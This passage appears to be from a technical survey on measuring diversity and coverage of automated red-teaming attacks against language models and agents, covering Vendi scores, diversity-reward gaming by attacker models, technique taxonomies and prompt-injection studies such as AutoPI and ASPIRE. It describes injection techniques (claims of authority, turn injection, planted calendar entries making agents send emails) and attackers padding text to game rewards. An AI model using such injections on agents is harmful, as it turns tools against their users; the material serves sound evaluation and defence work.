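2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × the sum over all pairs of [1 − similarity]

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that works more like a count. It takes the same pairwise similarities and gives the effective number of distinct items. *VendiRL* (2025) sets out the definition. Put the similarities in an *n* × *n* table *K*, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself, and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of *K*/*n*. These numbers summarise how the table divides into separate groups, and they add up to 1. The Vendi score is

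exp(−the sum over *i* of λᵢ ln λᵢ)

When attacks have a similarity of 1 within a type and 0 between types, the nonzero eigenvalues are each type's share of the attacks. The table compares three sets of 100 such attacks.

| 100 successful attacks | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of one type and 10 of another | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 10 types with 10 attacks each | 0.91 | 10 |
| 50 types with 2 attacks each | 0.99 | 50 |

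For the 90/10 split, 900 of the 4,950 pairs contain one attack of each type, so the mean distance is 900/4,950, or 0.18. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, which give a Vendi score of exp(0.325), or 1.4.

Mean distance levels off as the number of attack types grows. With *m* equally common types in a large set, it is about 1 − 1/*m*, which gives 0.5 for two types, 0.9 for ten and 0.98 for fifty. An attacker that finds 50 types instead of 10 therefore scores only 0.08 higher. Self-BLEU can be even less informative. If the attacks of each type are exact copies of one another and every other attack serves as a reference, each attack has a perfect match, so the diversity score is zero in all three rows.

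The Vendi score can overstate variety because small differences between rewordings add up. A hundred rewordings of a single attack, each with a similarity of 0.9 to every other, score 2.2, while two really different types of attack in a 90/10 split score only 1.4. A thousand such rewordings score 2.8. Friedman and Dieng leave the choice of similarity function to the user, and the score is only as meaningful as that choice. Evaluators can check their choice by scoring a set of plain rewordings of one attack, which should score close to 1.

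*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give rare items. For the 90/10 split, order 0.1 gives 1.9 because it counts the rare type almost fully, and infinite order gives 1.1 because it depends only on the most common type. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. If a red-teamer's low-order score is much higher than its infinite-order score, it has probably found several types of attack but mostly repeats one.

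### How methods built for variety were tested

Hong and colleagues rewarded their attacker for differing from everything it had written before, with one reward based on Self-BLEU and another on embedding similarity. They also gave it a bonus for randomness. They then scored the successful attacks with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, which are almost the same measures as the rewards. Their attacker got about as many toxic replies as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, or more, and its attacks were more varied on both measures. Embedding distance also rose when they rewarded only low Self-BLEU, which is a more independent result because the attacker wasn't being rewarded on the measure that improved.

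They also found 196 prompts that drew replies classed as toxic from Llama 2 7B Chat. But the published examples include a reply that college football isn't a real activity, which looks more confused than harmful. When Lee and colleagues later tried the same kind of attacker on this target with a different judge, they found no successes. Some of the variety in the original result may therefore have come from the judge's mistakes. *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds that rewards for differing in meaning from past attacks help at first but become less effective as training continues.

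At OpenAI, Beutel and colleagues first had a language model generate many different goals, then trained an attacker to make several attempts at each. From the second attempt on, they rewarded it for differing from the most similar of its earlier attempts, after removing the goal directions. They trained three copies of each attacker against GPT-4 Turbo. The results for jailbreaks were:

| Attacker | Mean distance | Mean distance with goals removed | Success rate |
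|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty rewards of Hong's team | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Several attempts, rewarded for overall variety | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, rewarded for variety of style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The attacker rewarded for variety of style scored 0.48 on the measure closest to its own reward, the highest of the trained attackers, so that score is partly a test of whether training worked. Its 0.14 on ordinary distance is more independent evidence, and is well above the 0.02 for the attacker trained only for success. Results varied a lot between copies, especially for attackers trained with the novelty rewards, whose success rate had a margin of ±42 points. Both attackers that made several attempts mostly did not pursue their assigned goals. A judge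 that checked for the particular goal counted only 3% of their attacks as successful, so much of the variety in the goals was not reflected in the results.

Lee and colleagues used a different training method, called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It trains the attacker to write each message with a probability proportional to that message's reward, instead of concentrating on the best one. If the reward were the success rate, an attacker choosing between the 90% and 85% pretexts would use them 51% and 49% of the time. The researchers then retrained the original model on all the good attacks found in the first step, giving each equal weight. Against the small model Gemma 2B, this second step raised the success rate from 12% to 85%. An attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98% on the same target by writing almost the same prompt every time.

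They scored variety by mean embedding distance, which their training did not reward, so their evidence is more trustworthy than that of Hong's team. But a GFlowNet spreads its probability over individual texts, so a technique with a million possible wordings will get more of it than an equally effective technique with ten. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) also report in *Stable-GFlowNet* that these attackers are unstable in training and prone to mode collapse, especially when the reward is noisy. This is partly because the method has to estimate the total reward of all possible texts to turn rewards into probabilities. Kwon and colleagues avoid that estimate by comparing attacks in pairs, which makes the total cancel out.

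*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) periodically trains the target to resist the attacks found so far, so those attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find different ones. The target's replies, rather than a measure of the text, push the attacker towards variety, so padding an old attack with new words should help only if the target's new defences are shallow.

One version of the search in *AGENTICRED*, Yuan and colleagues' system for designing programs, favours attacks that are far from its stored successes. The mean distance between successful attacks rises steadily during this search. Because the search selects for distance, the rise shows that the selection works but gives little evidence of whether the attacks use new ideas.

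Deng and colleagues added personas to RainbowPlus, which searches a grid like Rainbow Teaming's. Before rewriting a prompt, a language model invents a person, such as a political consultant or a parent at home, and then writes as that person would. On average over six targets, personas of everyday users raised the diversity score (one minus Self-BLEU) from 0.59 to 0.67, but the success rate only from 15% to 16%. Personas of expert red-teamers raised the diversity score to 0.63 and the success rate to 22%. The program chose personas for how well they suited the prompt, so the extra variety did not come from optimising the diversity score.

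Deng and colleagues also measure distance from the seed prompts, the HarmBench requests that the program starts from. They subtract the seed's embedding from each successful attack's embedding, then calculate the average distance between the resulting differences. Despite its name, the score measures how varied the changes to the seeds are, not how large they are. If every attack changed its seed in exactly the same way, the score would be zero, even if the change was large. Subtracting the seed roughly removes the attack's goal from the comparison. Everyday-user personas again had the highest average, at 1.76 compared with 1.70 without personas.

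A third measure subtracts the most similar failed prompt instead of the seed, to isolate whatever made the attack work. The three measures can disagree badly. When the program used everyday-user personas without the grid against Gemini 2.5 Flash, one minus Self-BLEU was 0.09, the lowest of the nine versions tested, but the distance based on failed prompts was 0.96, which tied for the highest. A paper that reported only one of these figures could have called the attacks nearly identical or unusually varied, depending on which it chose.

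The following table compares what each method rewarded or selected for with how its developers scored variety.

| Method | Rewarded or selected for | Scored by | Was the score independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | Low Self-BLEU and embedding similarity to earlier messages | Self-BLEU and embedding distance | No, except when they rewarded only one of the two |
| Several attempts with a style reward | Distance from earlier attempts, with goals removed | Mean distance, with and without goals removed | Partly |
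| GFlowNet with retraining | Toxic replies and natural wording | Mean embedding distance | Yes |
| *AGENTICRED*, diversity search | Distance from stored successes | Mean distance between successes | No |
| PersonaTeaming | How well the persona suits the prompt | Self-BLEU and two embedding distances | Yes, for the personas' contribution |

### How attackers game diversity rewards

All these measures, even an independent score, compare texts, but a developer wants to know how many different weaknesses the attacks exploit. Surface edits can make texts very different without exploiting a new weakness. Suppose the attacker always poses as the store manager, using the same 20 words. If it adds 80 random words to each message, and the random words never repeat, any two messages share only 20% of their words. The single-word diversity score rises from 0 to 0.8, but the attacks still exploit the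 same flaw, that the chatbot trusts anyone who claims to be the manager. Changing the random words also changes the embeddings, because the messages now mention different subjects.

Both measures can also underestimate variety. Two messages may differ by only a few words but work for different reasons, for instance if one claims authority and the other imitates an error report. Both measures would count them as near duplicates.

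When an attacker's reward includes diversity, surface edits such as padding are often the easiest way to increase it, because a new technique is hard to find and may fail. Without that reward, the attacker has little incentive to add padding. Wen and colleagues tested this by training their prompt-injection attacker with different diversity measures in its reward, then scoring each trained attacker on all of them. The table gives similarity scores, so lower numbers mean more variety.

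| Diversity reward | Word overlap (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a language model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language model's rating | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Word overlap and embedding similarity | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

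Each diversity reward greatly improved the measure it targeted, and the success rate never fell below 97%. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy throughout. The attacker rewarded for low word overlap changed capitalization and reworded its sentences. The one rewarded for low embedding similarity put an irrelevant random question in front of the same injection.

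Beutel and colleagues had seen a milder form of this. Their attacker could raise its diversity reward by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized long messages. They also found that the curiosity-driven attacker's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, although their mean distance was four times that of the success-only attacker's attacks.

### Making the measures harder to fool

One response is to score the attacks with several measures, including some not used in training, which catches the crudest cases. The attacker that Wen and colleagues rewarded for low word overlap produced slightly less varied attacks by embedding similarity than the attacker with no diversity reward (0.72 against 0.65, where higher means more alike). But the attacker rewarded for low embedding similarity also improved on word overlap and on the language model's rating, neither of which was in its reward.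 The irrelevant questions made its attacks score as more varied on all three measures. A second embedding model would probably count those questions as variety too, since they do change what the text is about.

Beutel and colleagues use a projection to separate an attack's style from its topic, which removes the variety that comes from the goals. But if an attack begins with a random question, the projection would count most of the variety this adds as style, even though the question is part of neither the goal nor the technique. Their length penalty limits such padding but doesn't prevent it, and it could also discourage techniques that need a long message.

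An evaluator can test for padding more directly by deleting one sentence at a time and sending the attack again. Sentences whose removal doesn't lower the success rate contribute little to the attack, so the evaluator can leave them out and measure variety on the rest. This takes many calls to the target, especially if its replies vary between tries. It also doesn't detect rewording, because the remaining sentences may make the same attack in different words.

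Comparing the vocabulary of successful and failed attacks takes less work. Deng and colleagues listed the words most characteristic of the successful attacks. For RainbowPlus without personas, most of these words came from a single attack style, which places the request in a historical setting. Its diversity score of 0.59 did not indicate this.

The most direct solution is for people to sort the successful attacks into groups by how they work. Wen's and Beutel's teams both discovered repetition by reading examples, but informal reading, unlike a formal sort, gives no number that others can compare. For example, readers who don't know which attacker wrote the messages might sort 100 successes into groups of 60, 25, 10 and 5. Treating the groups as completely distinct gives a Vendi score of 2.8. A language model could do the sorting at lower cost, but the one that Wen and colleagues used rated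 attacks containing the same injection as almost completely different.

People may also disagree about what counts as a different attack. Suppose that in the group of 60 messages, the attacker poses as the manager in 20, the owner in 20 and a technician in 20. One reader may call them all impersonation, which gives a score of 2.8, and another may make three groups, which gives 5.4. Neither is wrong. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this disagreement by counting techniques on a published list. Every evaluator then uses the same groups, but an attacker gets no credit for techniques that aren't on the list.

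## Measuring coverage of harms and attack techniques

Evaluators can measure an attacker's variety as its coverage of a published list, which is the share of entries on which it has succeeded. Some lists contain harms, the misbehaviours an attack might produce, such as revealing the shop's password or paying a false refund. Others contain techniques for producing those misbehaviours, such as impersonating the manager or switching to another language. An attacker that only impersonates the manager could cover every harm but just one technique.

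### What counts as covered

For a list of *m* entries,

coverage = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₘ) / *m*

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if the attacker has covered entry *i* and 0 if it hasn't. The evaluator has to choose a crediting rule, which states how much success an entry requires. Usually one verified success is enough.

An evaluator can also count the combinations of harm and technique that an attacker covers. Suppose there are ten harms and ten techniques, and an attacker succeeds once with each harm, using a different technique every time. It covers all the harms and all the techniques, but only 10 of the 100 combinations.

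Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) searches a grid of this kind, with ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning, crossed with ten styles of attack, such as role play. It keeps the best attack found so far in each cell, but that attack may still fail, so an evaluator should count only the cells with a successful attack.

### Harm lists and written policies

Harm lists vary greatly in length. AutoRedTeamer, which Andy Zhou and colleagues described in 2025, generates tests for 314 risk categories that earlier researchers compiled from government regulations and company policies. A longer list is harder to cover. An attacker that succeeds with one narrow request in each of ten broad categories covers 100% of the broad list, but only about 3% if those categories are divided into 314 narrow ones.

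*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) replaces lists of example requests with written policies. Its list has 14 entries, taken from the policy behind Meta's Llama Guard classifier. Each entry defines a category of unsafe replies, such as those that help with violent crime or invade someone's privacy, and the attacker may pursue any misbehaviour that the policy forbids. When a company changes its rules, it can rewrite a policy instead of collecting hundreds of new examples.

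Their crediting rule requires far more than one success. The attacker writes 10,000 prompts for a policy and covers it only if more than 1,000 of them are both successful and unique. A prompt is unique if its overlap in word pairs with every earlier success is below one third, so an attacker can't pass the threshold by making tiny changes to one prompt. In the main experiments, a prompt also had to draw an unsafe reply all five times it was tried. With *P* policies and *L* languages, coverage is the fraction of the *P* × *L* policy-language pairs that pass.

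Under this rule, an attacker with 900 unique successes in a category hasn't covered it. The rule suits comparisons of attackers, because a single lucky success or judging mistake isn't enough to count as coverage. It makes little sense for a developer who wants to know whether the target ever fails in that category.

Hu and colleagues tested several versions of their attacker on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also counted the topics among up to 1,000 successful attacks per policy and measured how closely the prompts resembled those of real users.

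| Version of the attacker | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success rate | Topics per policy | Resemblance to users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| No training, told to avoid the topic of an earlier success | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained on successful prompts | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained after removal of similar prompts | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
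| The same, with extra training on natural wording | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Coverage and success rate both rose with training. The crediting rule makes this likely, since a higher success rate pushes more policies past the 10% threshold. But the version with the highest success rate had the fewest topics and the least natural prompts. Adjustments that improved topic variety and naturalness lowered its success rate somewhat and reduced its coverage by one policy.

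The researchers trained the attacker only on the nine policies it already covered, and it then covered four of the other five. This is good evidence that it learned more than a set of topics. But Llama Guard 3 both selected the training examples and judged the final attacks, so some of the improvement may come from quirks of that model.

Harm coverage depends on the target as well as the attacker. The untrained version covered 9 policies on Llama 3.1 and 11 on Qwen 2.5 with the same prompts, so evaluators should compare attackers only on the same target.

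### How an omitted technique overstates robustness

A target has to resist every technique, because an attacker needs only one that works. Damianakis and Psounis express this with a survival rate *R*_c, the share of scenarios in which the target holds out against the best attacker restricted to class *c* of techniques. If an evaluation tests only the classes in a set *S*, it can find the lowest survival rate in *S*, and

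lowest *R*_c among the tested classes ≥ lowest *R*_c among all classes

The two sides are equal only if the tested classes include one on which the target does worst. Suppose the shop's chatbot withstands 95% of tests that use impersonation, 90% that use false urgency and 40% that make requests in another language. An evaluation that leaves out other languages will give a worst result of 90% instead of 40%.

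Damianakis and Psounis cite a case from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). An adaptive attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios at 150 attempts. Requiring the attacker to use turn injection, in which planted text imitates part of the conversation's format, raised its success rate to 64%.

An attacker that is free to use a technique may therefore use it too rarely or too poorly to reveal the weakness. Turn injection could even have counted as covered in the general search, since one success would have been enough. Coverage shows which techniques have worked, but measuring how well the target resists a particular technique requires a separate search restricted to that technique.

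### The AutoPI comparison

Damianakis and Psounis made technique coverage the main result of their comparison of AutoPI with three other attackers. Their list is PIAtlas, which they had presented in *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). It sorts injections by how the planted text is built, regardless of what it asks for or how it reaches the agent. The version they used has 34 techniques, which divide into 132 sub-techniques and belong to six classes:

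- presenting the text as an instruction that takes priority
- imitating a trusted source
- disguising the text so that filters can't read it
- applying social pressure
- inventing a role or a fictional situation
- dictating the form of the reply

The attackers are those from the equal-compute test on Qwen3.6-35B, plus AutoDojo, which uses a language model to revise its injections against each target. AutoPI's full version tries all 132 sub-techniques, while its seed version only reworks AgentDojo's ready-made injection.

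The success rates below come from the equal-compute comparison. The coverage figures come from longer runs in which the three competing methods had more than an equal share of compute. The last column gives the average number of techniques among 98 successes.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full version | 42.9% | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |
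| AutoPI, seed version | 68.2% | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (without the hardest group of tasks) | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full version but covered ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to comply. PIMiner's most common technique appeared in 93% of its successful attacks, whereas no technique appeared in more than 72% of those from AutoPI's full version.

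AutoPI's two versions give the clearest evidence of a trade-off between success rate and coverage of techniques, because they use the same attacker model and software. With 529 attempts per scenario, the seed version succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios and the full version in 42.9%. But 99% of the seed version's successes kept at least one technique from the original injection, and that version found no new techniques on the list after its first 100 attempts.

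Part of the full version's lead came from its larger number of attempts. It had covered 24 techniques after 100 attempts per scenario and needed the other 429 to reach 31. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill covered 22 and 21 with 100 attempts each. AutoPI's attempts are much cheaper, so including the extra ones is fair when comparing cost, but an evaluator with a limited number of target calls would see a small difference in coverage.

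The comparison also shows that measured coverage depends heavily on how detailed the list is. All but the seed version and AutoDojo succeeded at least once in each of the six classes, so a list of six entries would have given the full version, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill the same coverage. With 132 entries, the full version covers 59% and Climbing the Hill 29%.

AutoPI's full version missed three of the 34 techniques on the list, but each of those three worked for at least one rival. All 34 can therefore break this target, so 34 is a fair denominator. On a more robust target, nobody knows how many of the 34 could work, so low coverage may reflect the target's robustness as much as the attacker's limited range.

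### Checks against circularity

AutoPI searches the same list of techniques that Damianakis and Psounis use to score it. If they had credited each injection with the technique AutoPI attempted, it would have achieved broad coverage almost automatically.

They instead labelled the first success in each scenario that an attacker broke, afterwards and from the text alone. Claude Opus 5.5 read each injection three times in separate sessions, without being told the attacker, the scenario or the intended technique. It had to quote the words that supported each label, and a label counted if at least two of the three readings included it. In a sample of 132 successes from AutoPI's sweep of the list, 78% showed the intended technique, so labelling them by intended technique would have been wrong for the other 22%.

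This doesn't remove the advantage completely. AutoPI writes its injections from the same list of definitions that the labeller uses, so the labeller may recognise AutoPI's techniques more easily than those an attacker found on its own. Damianakis and Psounis also measured embedding distances, as a check that doesn't depend on the list. AutoPI's full version did best with one embedding model, and PIMiner did best with another. On the scenarios that the ready-made injection couldn't break, AutoPI's full version did best with both models.

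Another bias comes from the number of successes. Further successes can add techniques but never remove any, so an attacker that succeeds more often has more chances to cover the list. As with the diversity measures, the remedy is to compare equal numbers of successes. If an attacker has *N* successes and *N*ₜ of them show technique *t*, the average number of techniques among *k* randomly chosen successes is

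the sum over all techniques of [1 − C(*N* − *N*ₜ, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)]

where C(*N*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N*. A technique that appears in 4 of 400 successes, for example, will be present in about 69% of samples of 100, so it adds 0.69 to the average. Common techniques add almost 1 and very rare ones almost nothing.

Damianakis and Psounis used samples of 98 successes because the ready-made injection, the weakest attacker in the comparison, broke only 98 scenarios. At that sample size, AutoPI's full version leads PIMiner by 2.5 techniques instead of nine, but still leads Climbing the Hill by 6.4. Many of the full version's 31 techniques must therefore be rare among its successes. AutoPI also tries the ready-made injection first, so nearly a quarter of its successes are the same text with different goals. Without the scenarios that this text breaks, and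 with samples of 132 successes, the full version averages 26.0 techniques, PIMiner 20.8, AutoDojo 20.5 and Climbing the Hill 17.1.

### Where the lead disappears

The order reverses on IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use. PIMiner averaged 16.9 techniques, Climbing the Hill 13.5 and AutoPI's full version 8.8. The samples contained only eight successes because no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes on this benchmark.

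This is mostly because PIMiner combined more techniques in each injection, averaging 5.2 technique labels to AutoPI's 1.6. Eight successes therefore gave PIMiner about 42 labels and AutoPI about 13, which couldn't cover much of a list of 34. When Damianakis and Psounis cut the AgentDojo samples to eight, PIMiner led there too, by 14.3 to 10.1. AutoPI's full version overtook it at about 60 successes.

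The average Jaccard distance avoids much of this problem. The distance between two successes is the share of their combined techniques that only one of them uses, so it is 0 if they use the same techniques and 1 if they share none. On IPI Arena, the average was 0.90 for AutoPI's full version, 0.75 for PIMiner and 0.76 for Climbing the Hill. However, injections with few labels tend to score higher, because two short sets of techniques are less likely to overlap. IPI Arena is too small to show which attacker uses a broader range of techniques.

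The results for Haiku 5.5 are based on even fewer successes, with only six for AutoPI's full version. That version covered five of the six classes, while its three rivals covered four, two and one. Damianakis and Psounis report this as a lead of 25% to 400%, but a single different result could change these percentages considerably.

If an injection has five technique labels, coverage credits the attacker for all five, even if some contributed nothing. The evaluator can check which ones mattered by adapting the deletion test for padding to remove one technique at a time instead of one sentence. Crediting a technique only when it succeeds on its own is simpler, but it ignores techniques that work only in combination.

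### Unique vulnerabilities in ASPIRE

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) combines harms and techniques in one count. Its attacker, built at Google, looks for combinations of a consequence, an injection method and an environment, which is where the agent reads the planted text. For example, a calendar entry disguised as a routine task might make the agent send an email its user never asked for. Each combination that succeeds at least once counts as a unique vulnerability. For a success to count, a program must confirm that the harmful action took place, and the agent's record must connect that action to the planted text.

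ASPIRE has two search modes. The explorer looks for consequences it hasn't yet produced, while the exploiter fixes attacks that nearly worked and varies those that already work. He et al. ran each mode alone and then both together.

| Search | Success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter alone | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explorer alone | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploiter had a slightly higher success rate than the explorer but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The success rate is the share of tests that work, so an attacker can raise it by repeating tests that are likely to work. The combined search did best on both measures, which suggests that the two aims needn't conflict. But each mode normally proposes up to eight tests per round. If He and colleagues kept that limit when they ran each mode alone, the combined search could run twice as many tests,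 which would explain part of its lead in vulnerabilities.

The total of 96 can't be expressed as a share of all consequences, because ASPIRE invents them as it goes and there is no complete list. Inventing consequences lets it find harms that nobody had written down, but it also makes the total depend on how finely the program divides them, since two descriptions of one harm would count as two vulnerabilities. The explorer is instructed not to propose synonyms, but a language model won't always comply.

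There are complete lists of the agents' tools and environments. ASPIRE's attacks succeeded through all 27 environments and 60 of the 61 tools that read outside content. They made the agents misuse only 52 of the 90 tools that can change something, such as those that send money or delete files. He and colleagues highlight the first two results in their summary, but the third should matter more to a developer worried about damage. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks, the attacks reached only 27 of the 63 tools that can change something.

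Coverage can also rank defences differently from success rate. With no defence, ASPIRE succeeded in 52.4% of its tests on AgentDojo. PI-Guard, an injection detector, lowered this to 42.0%, while MELON, which reruns the task to detect actions the user didn't ask for, lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed more of the 96 unique vulnerabilities across both benchmarks than PI-Guard did (18 versus 12). All six of ASPIRE's injection methods still worked against every defence tested.

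With a third defence, Spotlighting, ASPIRE found 89 vulnerabilities, seven fewer than without it, but the successful attacks misused 58 of the tools that can change something, six more than on the undefended agents. He and colleagues suggest that a defence can make some attacks easier or steer the search towards better ones. Differences this small could also come from ordinary variation between runs, so evaluators should repeat the search before concluding that a defence has removed a particular vulnerability.

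### Incomplete and disputed lists

A coverage figure can be no better than the list it is measured against. Damianakis and Psounis compared their taxonomy, PIAtlas, with 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels, and found that these classify attacks in incompatible ways, such as by the attacker's goal, the route into the agent or the stage of the attack. Standards bodies also disagree on how to classify attacks. PIAtlas may prove to be a better classification, but Damianakis and Psounis call its completeness a falsifiable hypothesis and expect to add to it.

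Grouping the attacks by embeddings of how each was built, without using their labels, gives some support to PIAtlas's classes. The agreement between the groups and the classes was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. The classes therefore correspond to real differences in the text, though other divisions might fit equally well.

Adding entries to the list changes old scores. If the next version has six more techniques and AutoPI succeeds with none of them, its coverage will fall from 31 of 34 (91%) to 31 of 40 (78%), even though the attacker is the same. Evaluators should therefore name the version they used and keep the successful attacks so that others can relabel them. They should also report how many successes fit no entry. If 30 of 200 successes fit no entry, the list is missing something important, and a coverage of 91% would be misleading.

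Scoring the same attacks on a second list of categories, written by different authors, is a stronger test. If the same attacker still has the broadest coverage, the result probably doesn't depend on one team's categories. AutoPI can work with other lists, but Damianakis and Psounis have run it only with their own.

A list may also leave things out on purpose. PIAtlas omits how an injection reaches the agent, so an attacker could cover all 34 techniques using only emails and leave web pages untested. ASPIRE's environments account for this, but its six injection methods are much coarser than PIAtlas's techniques.

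### Success rates and severity within a cell

With the usual crediting rule, one success in 1,000 attempts fills a cell as completely as 900 do. ASPIRE's developers supplement coverage with normalised entropy, which measures how evenly an attacker's finds are spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of finds in category *i* and there are *K* categories, it is

−(the sum over *i* of *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) / ln *K*

The result is 1 if every category has the same share of successes and 0 if one category has all of them. With four techniques and 100 successes, an attacker with 25 successes per technique scores 1, and one with 97, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.12, though both have full coverage. For ASPIRE's consequences, the score was 0.90 when the attacker ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.59 when it ran on the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which concentrated on fewer kinds of harm.

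Evenness doesn't show how vulnerable the target is in each cell, so the evaluator also needs each cell's success rate and number of attempts. A cell with no successes in 5 attempts and one with none in 500 both count as uncovered, but the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 45% for the first (by the small-sample formula) and 0.6% for the second (by the 3/*n* rule). ASPIRE's map of results separates untested combinations from failed and partly successful ones for this reason.

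The order of the search can distort these rates. AutoPI stops attacking a scenario after its first success, and it tries most of the disguising techniques late. By then only the hard scenarios remain, so those techniques will look weaker than they are. An evaluator could try the techniques in random order, or give each one the same number of attempts on the same scenarios.

Cells also differ in how much they matter. A rude reply and the theft of every customer's address may each be one entry on the shop's harm list. To allow for this, an evaluator can give entry *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for severity and calculate

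weighted coverage = (sum of *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ) / (sum of *w*ᵢ)

Suppose an evaluator gives rude replies a weight of 1, false refunds 5 and stolen addresses 20. Attacker A covers the first two harms and attacker B only the third. A's coverage is 67% and B's is 33% if all harms count equally, but with these weights B leads by 77% to 23%. If the evaluator had given stolen addresses a weight of 5 instead, A would lead by 55% to 45%. Because the weights can decide the ranking, the evaluator should fix them before the test, explain them and publish the unweighted results too. The evaluator may also need to report the most serious harms separately, because finding rude replies, however many, doesn't make up for missing a stolen address.

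An evaluator could weight techniques by how often real attackers use them, since techniques have no severity of their own. Damianakis and Psounis found that participants in LLMail-Inject, a public competition against a defended email assistant, favoured kinds of injection that are underrepresented in common benchmarks. Such weights would soon go out of date and would give little credit for techniques that attackers haven't discovered yet.

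### Errors in labelling

To measure technique coverage, someone has to recognise each technique in the text, and mistakes affect rare techniques most. Suppose an attacker has 400 successes with two labels each, and one label in nine is wrong. That makes about 90 wrong labels, and just one can make an empty cell count as covered. Labelling errors therefore tend to inflate coverage, especially for attackers with many successes.

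The error rate in this example is close to a measured one. One of AutoPI's developers ruled on 120 disputed labels in a set of 64 texts without seeing which reading had produced them. A single reading found 87% of the sub-techniques in the resulting labels, and 89% of the sub-techniques it reported were correct. Requiring two of three readings to agree should reduce the errors, but by less than using three independent labellers would, because the same model did all three readings.

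Agreement between labellers is the usual check, but simple percentages can mislead. If two people each mark a rare technique in 5% of texts at random, they will agree on 90.5% of the texts, because they both leave most of them unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this example kappa is zero. Damianakis and Psounis instead report the Jaccard agreement, which is the number of labels two readings share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques, so the finest level of the list is the least reliable. For instance, AutoDojo's four successes against Haiku 5.5 all used the same text. The readings matched on its technique but not on its sub-technique, so AutoDojo gets credit for one technique and no sub-techniques.

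Missing labels can bias the comparison too. The labelling model's safety filter blocked about 5% of the readings, and Damianakis and Psounis left out any text with fewer than two readings. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B, this removed 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner had broken and 5% of those that Climbing the Hill had broken, but at most three for each of the other attackers. PIMiner's count of 22 techniques may therefore be slightly too low.

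A stricter rule for rare techniques has little downside. Damianakis and Psounis required all three readings to agree on the few successes against Haiku 5.5. An evaluator could also have people check every technique that appears in only one or two successes, or recalculate coverage without those techniques. If an attacker's lead disappears when its single-success cells are removed, the lead may be due to labelling errors.

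## Comparing finds with known attacks and human red-teamers

A successful attack that fits no entry on a list of techniques may be new, or the list may have left out a technique that red-teamers already knew. To find out, the evaluator compares the attack with a reference set, a collection of attacks that count as known for the test.

### Choosing what counts as known

| Reference set | What a find outside it shows |
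|---|---|
| Research papers and public collections | The attack is probably new to the field |
| The attacker's own training data | The attacker didn't simply repeat what it had read |
| Attacks that people found on the same target | The attacker adds something to human red-teaming |
| The developer's internal records | The developer has learned something |

Google keeps records of the last kind for its Workspace products, cataloguing new attacks from its own red-teamers and from outside programmes.

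Public collections of attacks can be very incomplete. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe the contest behind the IPI Arena benchmark, in which people made 8,648 successful injections against 13 models in late 2025. The organisers published 95 of them, about 1%. This sample is unrepresentative, because all 95 were aimed at one open model and none could break a closed one. The organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes that test AI.

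The size of the reference set also affects the score. A simple measure of an attack's novelty is its distance from the most similar known attack:

novelty of *x* = the smallest value of [1 − similarity(*x*, *r*)] over all *r* in the reference set

Adding attacks to the set can lower this number but never raise it, so a small or old set makes an attacker look inventive. The contest keeps producing new material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five rounds between the start of 2026 and August, and a reference set from the end of 2025 would contain nothing from them.

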